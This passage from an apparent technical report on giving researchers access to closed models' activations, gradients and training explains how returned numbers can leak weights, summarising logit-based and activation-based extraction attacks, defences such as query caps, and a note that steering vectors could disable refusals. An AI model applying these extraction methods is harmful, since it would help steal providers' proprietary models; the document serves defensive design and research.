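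| The 10 highest-scoring prompts for each neuron | 2.4 MB | working out what individual neurons respond to |
| The difference between two averages | 20 KB | building a steering vector |

Raw vectors, as in Grant A, let the researcher explore freely and check whether a surprising score comes from an error in the code.

Researchers can do activation patching on a remote model without downloading activations. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, one prompt is "The Louvre is located in the city of" and the other is the same sentence about the Colosseum. They copy the activation at the last token of "Colosseum", at one early layer, into the corresponding place in the Louvre run. The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". The vector stays on the server, and the researcher can measure the effect with a single number, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

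To find out where the model uses the fact, she repeats this for every layer and every token. With 61 layers and a prompt of 10 tokens, that takes 610 runs. The 610 results take up 1.2 KB, whereas the vectors would take up 12 MB. She has almost no need to see the vectors, because she is studying their effect.

Returning all of a sparse autoencoder's feature values for a prompt is close to returning the activation itself, even though the list is much smaller (about 600 bytes for 100 active features, instead of 20 KB). Anyone who also has the autoencoder can use the list to rebuild a good approximation of the raw vector. A provider can prevent this by returning only a few features that the grant names.

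Averages over many prompts need a minimum number of prompts, because an average over one prompt is simply its raw vector. Overlapping requests cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher obtains the average *m*<sub>10</sub> over ten prompts and then the average *m*<sub>11</sub> over the same ten and one more. The vector for the additional prompt is

$$x = 11\,m_{11} - 10\,m_{10}$$

provided the server returns the averages precisely enough. Top-10 lists raise a different question when the text comes from the provider, as in Garçon, where the examples came from the training data. The list then reveals pieces of that data.

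Permission to change activations should be separate from permission to read them. Someone who can add vectors to the residual stream can change what the model does, perhaps including whether it refuses dangerous requests, even if the server returns only text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that transparent access may help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. When users are allowed to steer a model, the server should therefore at least log the vectors they add and the resulting text.

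### Gradients

A researcher can request a gradient in the same way. She chooses an activation *x* and defines a loss or another number *m* that she wants to explain, such as the difference between the two logits above. The server runs the model forward to compute *m*, then backwards from *m* to *x*. NNsight attaches a hook to this backward pass, so she can save the gradient like any other value or change it during the pass, for instance by setting it to zero at one layer. The server doesn't have to compute gradients for the weights.

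Garçon and Petals also provide gradients. Petals servers return gradients with respect to activations and never update their own layers, so several people can train small additions to the same model at once.

One important use is attribution patching, for which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide code. It estimates the result of patching without doing it. If *x* is an activation in the Louvre run and *x′* is the corresponding one in the Colosseum run, then

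$$m(x') - m(x) \approx (x' - x)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every layer and token, so two forward runs and one backward run can replace the 610 patched runs. The server can again multiply the vectors itself and return 610 numbers. The estimate is a linear approximation of the model's response and can be badly wrong for a big change, so researchers often use it to choose a few places and then run the actual patches there.

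### The dispute over submitted code

In an online discussion in 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed on whether a company with secret weights should accept hooks from users. Those in favour pointed out that interpretability now deals mostly with the residual stream. They thought that reading it and adding vectors to it, even at only one layer, would support a large majority of the work on frontier models. The hooks for this contain just a few simple operations. NNsight translated them into a graph before running them, and its engineers reportedly saw little risk that anyone could insert malicious code.

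The reply was that accepting any submitted code gives an attacker more to work with than accepting none. Even harmless-looking operations pass through a large amount of software that has access to the weights, and a mistake anywhere in that software could let a carefully built request read memory it should not. A service that accepts no code avoids this problem by offering a fixed set of requests in which the user only fills in the details.

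The simplicity argument partly undermines the case for accepting code. If a handful of operations is enough, the provider can program them itself and offer each one as a fixed request, such as reading a layer, adding a vector, patching from one prompt to another, or returning a score. The case for accepting code then rests on experiments that don't fit these requests, such as those that need a new attention mechanism or a new measure. These may be a small share of requests but still include much of the most original work. The simplicity argument is also out of date, because it relied on the graph and the current server runs Python. Even then, NNsight supported 217 basic tensor operations, which is more than a handful.

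The graph may be worth keeping because a server can inspect it before running it. NNsight could already work out the shape of every value in advance to help users find errors. A provider could use the same calculation to add up the sizes of the saved values and reject a request that exceeds its limit. With arbitrary Python, it is often impossible to know what a program will return without running it.

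Fixed requests also slow research, because a researcher with a new method must wait until the provider has programmed it. A company could reduce the delay by giving most users fixed requests and reviewing graphs from the few who need more. Either way, the server has to confine each user to her own prompts. Inference servers process many people's prompts together in one batch, and a hook with access to the whole batch can read other users' activations. vLLM Hook therefore extracts each request's portion of the batch before storing anything.

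## What returned numbers reveal about the weights

A server that refuses every request for the weights still returns numbers computed with them. A researcher who collects enough of these numbers can sometimes calculate some of the weights. How many she can calculate depends on where in the model the numbers come from, and especially on whether she knows both the inputs and the outputs of a weight matrix.

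Through any interface, a 20 KB response can reveal at most 20 KB of information about the weights, however cleverly someone chose the request. If the smallest useful copy of the reference model is 500 GB, a thief has to receive at least 500 GB in total. Text is a very slow way to get that much. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* that a label chosen from *K* possible ones carries at most log₂ *K* bits. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000 therefore carries at most about 17 bits, and the thief would need more than 230 billion tokens. This is only a lower bound, and practical methods come much closer to it through some interfaces than others.

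### Logits

The unembedding, the model's last matrix *W*, turns the final stream vector *g* into the logits *z = Wg*. In the reference model *g* has 10,000 entries and *z* has about 160,000, so the logits cannot all vary independently. A tiny model with a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} g_1 \\ g_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

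The third logit is always the sum of the first two. Anyone who sees the logits for a few prompts can notice this and conclude that the stream is two numbers wide and that the third row of *W* is the sum of the other two.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this reasoning to commercial models. They sent many random prompts and used the resulting logit vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q*. This matrix equals *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the unknown final vectors. The rank of *Q*, meaning the largest number of independent columns, cannot exceed the width of the stream. Each new logit vector is independent of the earlier ones until the number of prompts reaches that width, after which every new vector is a linear combination of earlier ones.

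A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, shows where the change happens. It also yields the last matrix in the form *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix as wide as the stream. The rank argument cannot determine *G*, because a model with the last matrix *WG* and the final vectors *G*⁻¹*g* would produce the same logits:

$$(WG)(G^{-1}g) = Wg$$

For the reference model, this leaves 100 million of the matrix's 1.6 billion numbers open.

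The method found the width of five of six open models to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it reported 757 instead of 768, and Carlini and colleagues traced the difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

At the time, OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of only the five most likely tokens, not full logit vectors. It also let users add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens. Carlini and colleagues combined these features to lift any token into the top five, read its logprob and correct for the bias. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last matrix of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and found that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200. They estimated that recovering its full last matrix would cost $2,000, but did not extract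 it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. As one fix, Carlini and colleagues suggest refusing requests that use a logit bias and logprobs together, because having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. The sum test applies here, since each feature has ordinary uses. Separating the features doesn't fully prevent the attack, because Carlini and colleagues could still use a logit bias without logprobs to work out logits from which token ranked first, at about four queries per logit.

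These methods are unnecessary when a research interface returns full logits. In the three-neuron experiment described earlier, NNsight returned them for every token of the prompt, at 320 KB per token. For the reference model, eleven prompts of 1,000 tokens each would return more than 10,000 logit vectors, enough to find the width and *WG*. The vectors would take up about 3.5 GB, slightly more than the matrix itself, which takes up 3.2 GB, or 0.16% of the model.

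Later work has tried to narrow down *G*. Most models rescale the final vector to a fixed length before the last matrix, so all the vectors lie on a sphere, which the matrix stretches into an ellipsoid. Someone who fits an ellipsoid to the logits learns *G* up to a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model of width 64. For larger models, they estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for OpenAI's babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo prices. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, and by a rough extrapolation the fit would take thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model. The opportunity had also shrunk, since by October 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial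 provider that offered logprobs, and only for a handful of models.

Nobody has published a way to recover the layers below the last matrix in a production model. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for doing so, because the rest of the model is non-linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers an explanation from a toy network with a single feed-forward block below the last layer. There, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the block's first matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of logits would determine them.

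The proportion is so high because the toy's inputs vary in only 8 of 64 directions. Real models may leave far fewer directions unused. GPT-2 Small, for example, appears to use 757 of 768 in its last layer. A thief also does not need the original weights, since any weights that produce the same outputs are just as useful. The lower layers are more likely protected by the difficulty of finding such weights. Even this protection may not hold in principle. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites a proof by Liu and Moitra that, under a theoretical model, someone can infer the parameters of any low-rank language model through its API.

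### Activations on both sides of a matrix

Most weights of a transformer belong to matrices that work like the unembedding: they take a vector *x* and return *y = Wx*. If a researcher sees *x* as well as *y*, nothing remains ambiguous. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0), which is the first column of *W*, and the input (0, 1) gives the second column, (1, 3). The inputs need not be this convenient. As many independent inputs as *x* has entries are always enough. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*,

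$$Y = WX \quad\text{and therefore}\quad W = YX^{-1}$$

In the reference model, a square matrix with 10,000 rows and columns takes up 200 MB. The 10,000 outputs that determine it are 20 KB each, so they also take up 200 MB. If the researcher read the inputs from ordinary prompts instead of choosing them herself, she must download those too, which adds another 200 MB. Rounding each number to 2 bytes introduces small errors, which extra input-output pairs can reduce. Linear maps thus come close to the limit of one byte of weights for each byte received.

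Grant A, the earlier example, also returns 10,000 vectors of 10,000 numbers, but it does not reveal a matrix. The researcher knows her prompt and sees the stream at layer 40. Dozens of attention and feed-forward blocks lie between the two, so she does not have both the input vector and the matching output vector for any single matrix.

Even one reading point can expose weights if it is at either end of the model. Before the first layer, a token's stream is its row of the embedding matrix, so anyone who can read there gets 20 KB of exact weights for each new token. After the last layer, a researcher who can read both the final stream and the logits has the inputs and outputs of the unembedding matrix. With about 10,000 such pairs, she can calculate the matrix itself, which Carlini and colleagues recovered only up to an unknown linear transformation *G*.

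Permission to edit activations makes the weights even easier to recover. In the three-neuron experiment, each edited neuron shifted the stream along its own row of the block's second matrix. A researcher who sets one neuron at a time and reads the stream directly after the block gets one row per edit. With 40,000 neurons, 40,000 edits would give her the whole 800 MB matrix. If she can read the stream only several layers later, the row is mixed with the changes it caused in the layers in between, and this simple calculation no longer works.

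### Attention heads

Softmax makes an attention head nonlinear by turning its comparisons between tokens into proportions. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* that a single head is still easy to recover for someone who can submit any vectors and see exact outputs.

The proof uses very short inputs. With one token, the proportion is always 1, so the comparison has no effect and the head becomes a linear map. With two tokens, softmax has a simple inverse, so each output gives one linear equation for the weights that make the comparison. If each vector has *d* entries, a number of queries proportional to *d*² is enough. If the comparison matrix has a low rank *r*, as is common in practice, that number falls to the order of *rd*. For *d* = 10,000 and *r* = 128, that means on the order of 1.3 million queries instead of 100 million, each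 returning a single number.

The one-token case also applies to real models. If a server lets a researcher read the residual stream before and after an attention block, she could use 10,000 different one-token prompts to calculate the combined matrix the block uses to pass on information. The first token of a longer prompt works the same way because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also show that a single head's weights can be approximately recovered even when the outputs contain small errors. If the user sees only the sum of several heads' outputs, however, different weights can give exactly the same results. As with Khilar's toy network, this protects the original weights but not the function they perform. A server that returned each head's output separately would probably remove this protection, since the user could then work on each head separately.

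### Feed-forward blocks

If a researcher can read the vector on either side of the non-linear function in a feed-forward block, she can treat each of the block's two matrices as a linear map. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied the harder case in which she can choose any input vector for the whole block but sees only the raw output vector the server returns.

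Their method uses the block's curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of an output changes as the input moves. Take any weighted sum *s* of the block's outputs. Its second derivatives form the matrix

$$\nabla^2 s(x) = \sum_j c_j\, w_j w_j^{\top}$$

where *w<sub>j</sub>* contains the incoming weights of neuron *j*. The factor *c<sub>j</sub>* depends on the input and on the chosen sum, but *w<sub>j</sub>* is the same every time. Different sums of the outputs therefore give different mixtures of the same ingredients, and with enough mixtures an optimisation program can separate them. It recovers the direction of each *w<sub>j</sub>* but not its length.

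The server does not return second derivatives, so Hasan and Vassilev estimated them by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. This takes 2*d*² + 1 queries for a block with *d* inputs. They tested the method on small image classifiers with 64 inputs and 128 neurons per block, where it took 8,193 queries. All 16 mixtures came from the same set of responses. The average alignment (the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between a recovered direction and the true one) was 0.92 for networks using the GELU activation function and 0.94 for those using SiLU. About nine in ten directions had an alignment above 0.9.

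These results are clearly better than chance, but they are not a copy of the matrix, since a cosine of 0.92 still means an angle of about 23 degrees. Hasan and Vassilev therefore kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted everything else in the block to another 12,000 input-output pairs. With the resulting block in place, the original classifier gave the same answer as before on 93% of images with GELU and 95% with SiLU. But the rest of the classifier was unchanged, and the main experiments include no block fitted without the recovered directions, so the agreement does not show how much the directions contributed.

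The tests of defences matter more for providers. When the server rounded each output to four decimal places, the average alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.33, and no direction was above 0.9. The attackers then compared inputs that were further apart, which made the differences between outputs large relative to the rounding error, and the alignment returned to 0.92. Adding random noise of a similar size failed in the same way. Coarser rounding might work, but a provider would have to test it against attackers who adapt and check that the outputs are still useful for research.

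The method becomes much less efficient as models grow. The right-hand column below is this reference's own extrapolation from the formula and assumes the method would work at that size at all.

| | Experiment | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the block | 64 | 10,000 |
| Neurons | 128 | 40,000 |
| Queries | 8,193 | about 200 million |
| Returned vectors, at 2 bytes per number | 1 MB | 4 TB |
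| Weights in the block | 33 KB | 1.6 GB |

The attacker would receive 4 TB of data, twice the size of the entire model, and recover only the directions of the first matrix in one block. But a provider should not treat 4 TB as a safety margin, because the general limit rules out only methods that need less data than the size of the weights they recover. It does not rule out an attack on the whole block that is up to 2,500 times more efficient. On the other hand, many current language models use gated blocks, in which two sets of incoming weights interact, and Hasan and Vassilev leave these for future work.

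### Gradients

A gradient passes through a matrix in the opposite direction from an activation. Suppose again that *y = Wx*, and let *δ* be the gradient of some loss *L* with respect to *y*. The chain rule gives two further gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\, x^{\top}$$

The gradient with respect to the activation *x* is a linear function of *δ*, so it reveals *W* just as forward activations do. With the two-by-two matrix from before, a researcher could define the loss as the first entry of *y*. Then *δ* = (1, 0), and the gradient at *x* is (2, 1), the first row of *W*. In the reference model, 10,000 such gradients of 20 KB each would reveal a square matrix. If she can set the loss only at the model's final output, *δ* depends on all the later layers, and she would have to read *δ* as well.

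The gradient with respect to the weights is as large as the matrix, but for a single token it contains much less information. If *x* = (5, 7) and *δ* = (1, 0), its rows are (5, 7) and (0, 0), and none of these numbers comes from *W*. In the reference model, the 200 MB gradient of a square matrix for one token consists of the products of two 20 KB vectors, the activation and the error signal. It reveals these two vectors, and both could help someone who also reads other points. The serious exception is that users who can write any loss they like can include the weights in it directly. The gradient of half the sum of all squared weights is the weights themselves. A server should therefore accept only losses computed from the model's activations or outputs.

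In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) examined how much gradients help someone reconstruct a network when they otherwise see only its inputs and outputs. They studied gradients with respect to the input, which some services might offer to explain a model's decisions. One such gradient completely reveals a purely linear model. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* ReLU neurons, which output zero in place of negative numbers, they proved that a number of queries proportional to *h* log *h* is enough to reconstruct the network.

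The gradient of such a network stays constant until a neuron switches on or off. It then changes by exactly that neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. Someone who finds all these changes has recovered the network's weights, except for some signs that she can work out afterwards. Without gradients, she would need roughly n times as many queries, where n is the number of inputs to the network.

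For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the gradients as well as the answers. A small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. For two larger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. The advantage shrank as the networks became more complex, so a hundredfold reduction is not a safe assumption for a language model.

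Newer results support the same conclusion. In *MEGEX* (2021), Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara used gradients to copy image classifiers without any images of their own. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, reports that copying a classifier this way took 2.5 million queries on one set of photographs, while a method without gradients took 20 million to reach the same accuracy. The review describes raw gradients as "near-parameter oracles" but warns that such large query counts do not show that every gradient interface can be exploited with few queries.

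Smoothing the gradients is an unreliable defence. Milli and colleagues found that having the server average gradients over slightly altered inputs made almost no difference. According to *SoK*, similar processing made gradients less useful to Miura and colleagues on one image dataset but not on two others.

### How far anyone has got

No published work shows the extraction of a complete frontier model through activations, gradients or logits. The largest networks that researchers have recovered from their outputs are far smaller. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used only predicted labels to recover trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. By comparison, a single feed-forward block of the reference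 model has 40,000 neurons.

Biswas and colleagues had more trouble copying larger networks, even though their software could look up gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights instead of estimating them. On two networks trained to classify photographs, their copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues explain why methods of this kind fail on commercial language models:

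- Users submit tokens, so they cannot change an input by a tiny amount.
- The models use activation functions other than ReLU.
- Attention, normalisation and residual connections do not fit the methods.
- The models are orders of magnitude larger.
- The outputs have limited precision.

These obstacles apply to an API that accepts text, and an activation interface removes some of them. A researcher who can write vectors into the stream can change them by as little as she likes. If she can read the inputs and outputs of one block, she doesn't have to deal with the others. The failure of attacks on text APIs is therefore weak evidence that a research interface is safe. If a server let users read the inputs and outputs of every matrix without a volume limit, they could extract the model with existing methods, using about 2 TB of outputs and a lot of routine arithmetic.

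### Imitation

Someone can also copy what a model does without learning its weights, by collecting its answers to many prompts and training another model to give the same answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a substitute model and cites research that came close to GPT-3.5's performance this way with few resources. By contrast, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts recovering the actual parameters among the most technically challenging forms of extraction.

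Two networks can give similar answers without having similar weights. Biswas and colleagues explain that two neurons in the same layer can swap places, together with their connections, without changing any output. They add that, in a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

Imitation requires only text, so a provider cannot prevent it by refusing access to activations. Richer outputs make imitation more efficient because a logit vector covers every possible next token, whereas a text answer shows only one. A provider that worries about imitation has to watch for unusually large collections of answers, among ordinary customers as much as researchers. The imitating model may lack abilities that the collected answers did not show, but its owner can run and retrain it outside the provider's control.

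### Points that should not be open together

The most useful precaution is to avoid granting access to both sides of the same matrix. The table lists combinations to avoid and what a provider could offer instead.

| Access granted | What a user could calculate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits at more than 10,000 token positions | the stream's width, and the unembedding up to *G* | logits of a few fixed tokens, or the difference between two |
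| Final stream and full logits | the unembedding | only one of them |
| Stream before the first layer | rows of the embedding matrix | reading from a middle layer |
| Input and output of one matrix | that matrix | the stream at one layer |
| Setting single neurons and reading the stream right after the block | one row of weights per edit | a score from the final output |
| Activation gradients on both sides of one matrix | that matrix | attribution scores that the server computes |
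| Any input to one block and its raw output | directions of the first-layer weights, so far only in small networks | adding a vector to the stream and returning text or a score |

These alternatives still allow much of the work described earlier, such as training probes on one layer, steering, and patching that returns a single number. They limit research on the inside of a particular block more, because a researcher studying how a block transforms its input has good reason to look at both the input and the output. The provider could run the analysis itself and return the findings, or grant a few hundred input-output pairs, far fewer than the 10,000 that determine a square matrix.

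A server has to apply these rules across requests, because the same model computes nearly the same activations each time it runs a given prompt. One researcher could read a matrix's input in March and its output in April, or two researchers could each read one side for the same prompts. The provider therefore has to keep a record for the whole model as well as for each person, as it does with budgets. The easiest solution is to allow reads only at the same few points for everyone, several layers apart.

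Returning numbers at lower precision gives limited protection. Storing each number in 1 byte instead of 2 halves the maximum amount of information in it, but Hasan and Vassilev's experiments show that an attacker can often choose queries for which the lost digits matter little. In Khilar's toy model, adding noise increased the error in the recovered last matrix proportionally, but the width remained visible even when the noise was about as strong as the logits. If the server draws new noise for every request, a user can also reduce its effect by repeating the request and averaging the answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest hiding the width by adding artificial dimensions to the last layer, and they used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 numbers wide.

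Limits on the number of queries are more dependable, but there is no sharp threshold at 10,000 vectors. A user with 5,000 input-output pairs can work out what a matrix does to any linear combination of those inputs. If activations from ordinary text mostly lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the residual stream, this may be nearly everything that matters about the matrix.

A cap on total volume does not depend on such details. RAND's example of 1 GB per researcher per month would limit even a researcher using an unpublished method. Known methods would give a researcher who reads only one middle layer far less than 1 GB.

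## Training jobs that never hand over the weights

A provider can let researchers train a model without giving their scripts access to the weights. The provider runs the training on its own servers, and the researchers choose what the model learns from. The more of the training procedure they control, the more research they can do.

| | Managed job | Training calls | Free script |
|---|---|---|---|
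| What the researcher controls | the data and a few settings | each batch, the loss, the rewards and the timing of updates | everything |
| Where her training code runs | she writes none | on her own machine | beside the weights |
| What she gets back | access to the trained model | logprobs, generated text, the location of a saved adapter | anything the script can read |
| What it suits | teaching a model a known task | testing new objectives and reward schemes | also new architectures and losses on activations |
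| Base weights stay with the provider | yes, unless she may download a merged model | yes, unless she may download a merged model | no |

Google's tuning service for its closed Gemini models is a typical managed job. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500, and picks a base model. She can also change the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the learning rate (the size of each update), though Google recommends leaving all three alone on the first attempt. When the job ends, she gets an address for sending prompts to the tuned model.

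A provider can easily define a grant for this kind of training job because it knows in advance which program will run, can inspect the whole dataset before training starts, and can count the jobs. But the researcher can study only the provider's own training method. To test whether a model becomes more honest when training penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, for example, she would have to change the loss function, and the service has no setting for that.

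Some services let customers supply part of the training objective. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, a customer can write a function that grades the model's answers, as AWS describes in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. The function runs on Lambda, Amazon's service for small programs. Because it grades the model's answers, it doesn't need to run on a machine with access to the weights.

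### Closed models that customers can still tune

Managed tuning of closed models became harder to get in 2026. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May. Since 2 July it has also turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start jobs. Models they have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January 2027.

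Microsoft offers OpenAI's models on its own cloud and is keeping tuning open for longer. In a June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to let existing customers train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027, and to run the resulting models until October 2027. In May, Microsoft released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 with restricted access.

Access to fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude has narrowed. When fine-tuning of the small Claude 3 Haiku became generally available, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude models. AWS accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for a model once it has "legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku reached in the US regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS shut the model down there in September.

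Google and Amazon still offer tuning for their own models. Google's instructions from March 2026 use Gemini 2.5 Flash as their example, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists security controls for tuning, which suggests customers can tune this newer model too. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

Outside researchers cannot count on managed jobs to study a company's strongest closed model, because the models on offer are mostly older or smaller. They also have to plan for those models being retired. A researcher who publishes a result about a GPT-4o model tuned through OpenAI's own service will not be able to rerun the experiment there after January 2027.

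### Tinker, call by call

Tinker, a service from the US company Thinking Machines, splits a training run into separate calls. It started as a private test on 1 October 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that researchers at Stanford University and the AI safety lab Redwood Research were already using it. In December the company opened it to everyone and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*).

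The researcher writes the training loop as an ordinary Python program on a computer that needs no GPU, and Tinker's servers do the heavy computation. Slightly simplified, a complete run looks like this:

```python
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", rank=32)

for batch in batches:
    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))

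trainer.save_state("checkpoint-001")
```

The opening call attaches a new LoRA adapter to the chosen model. Everything after it trains, uses or saves that adapter.

`forward_backward` takes a batch of token sequences and the name of a loss. To teach the model that "The opposite of hot is" should continue with "cold", the researcher gives "cold" a weight of 1 and the prompt tokens a weight of 0, so only the answer counts toward the loss. The server runs the model forward to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient, which it adds to a running total for the adapter. It returns the logprob of each target token and the total loss. With the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the logprob of "cold" would be −0.17 and the loss 0.17.

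The call does not yet change the adapter, so the researcher can first add up gradients from several batches. Thinking Machines' client reference, *TrainingClient*, also mentions gradients among the returned values, although the company's *Tinker Documentation* from November 2025 lists only logprobs and the loss for the built-in loss functions. A company that copied this design for a secret model should keep the gradients on the server.

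`optim_step` applies the accumulated gradient. The researcher sends a learning rate and a few other settings, and the server updates the adapter with Adam, a standard method that scales each step by running averages of past gradients.

`sample` sends prompts to a snapshot of the model with its current adapter and returns the generated tokens. Later training does not change the snapshot, so the researcher decides when to replace it with a newer one.

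`save_state` stores the adapter and Adam's running averages on the server so that training can resume later. The researcher receives a path, such as `tinker://run-id/weights/checkpoint-001`, which she can use in later calls but which contains no weights. The checkpoint never expires unless she sets a lifetime, which can be between one hour and ten years.

Together these calls are enough for reinforcement learning. The program samples several answers to each prompt, grades them on the researcher's machine, and sends them back with a number called the advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than average. By the time the server trains on an answer, the model may differ slightly from the version that wrote it. One of Tinker's built-in objectives corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by a ratio of two probabilities:

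$$\sum_t \frac{p_{\text{now}}(t)}{p_{\text{sampled}}(t)}\,\text{adv}_t$$

If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it and has 0.25 now, its advantage counts 1.25 times.

The product page for Thinking Machines' *Tinker* gives an example from safety research. A group at Stanford rewarded a model when its written reasoning helped a second model, acting as a monitor, predict how the first model's answers would change if the question were different. Two rounds of training on Tinker raised the accuracy of these predictions from 68.2% to 83.5% on 800 held-out questions. This was a single run with a small open model, but the method goes far beyond what a managed job would allow, and it required no access to the model's files.

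Because the calls are separate, a provider can also choose which ones to permit. A researcher without `optim_step` can measure the loss on her data but cannot change the model. A researcher without `sample` can train the model but can observe its behaviour only through logprobs. This could suit a provider that does not want a certain model to generate text outside its logged service.

Tinker's customers train open models, whose weights they could also download elsewhere. The service shows that people can do a lot of training without handling the weights themselves, but it has not had to protect a secret model from its own users.

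### A custom loss without custom code

The loss in `forward_backward` comes from a fixed list, which had three entries in November 2025. The menu of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* showed five by August 2026. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how Tinker uses the chain rule to let researchers train with a loss that is not on the list. They don't have to send the server a Python function, which would bring back the dispute over submitted code.

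Let *θ* be the numbers in the adapter and *ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …* the logprobs of the target tokens. If the loss *L* is any differentiable function of the logprobs, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor ∂*L*/∂*ℓᵢ* depends on the researcher's loss, but her computer can work it out from the logprobs alone. The factor ∂*ℓᵢ*/∂*θ* requires the weights, but it is the same whatever loss she chose. The two computers can therefore divide the work:

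1. The researcher sends the tokens. The server runs the model forward and returns the logprobs.
2. Her computer calculates the loss and its derivatives *cᵢ* = ∂*L*/∂*ℓᵢ*, and sends these coefficients to the server.
3. The server runs forward again, then backwards from a simpler "surrogate" loss in which the coefficients are fixed numbers:

$$S = \sum_i c_i\,\ell_i \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i c_i\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

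Thinking Machines illustrates the method with the sum of squared logprobs as the loss. Suppose there are two target tokens with logprobs −1 and −2. The loss is 1 + 4 = 5. The derivative of *ℓ²* is 2*ℓ*, so the coefficients are −2 and −4, and the surrogate is

$$S = -2\ell_1 - 4\ell_2$$

At the current logprobs, *S* equals 10 instead of 5. The difference doesn't matter because the update uses only the gradient, which is the same. A step against the gradient raises both logprobs towards zero and pushes the second twice as hard. The gradients match only for the current adapter, so the researcher's computer has to calculate new coefficients after every update.

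The server does not need a special function for this, because the client can send a custom loss as a normal training request with unusual weights. The server's ordinary supervised loss is minus the weighted sum of the logprobs, so the client can submit the coefficients with their signs reversed as weights, here 2 and 4. The code of a third-party client, North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, does this.

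The messages are small. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the server returns 1,000 logprobs and the researcher sends 1,000 coefficients, about 4 KB in each direction at 4 bytes per number. The method also prevents the researcher from including the weights in the loss, since she can only choose the coefficient for each logprob.

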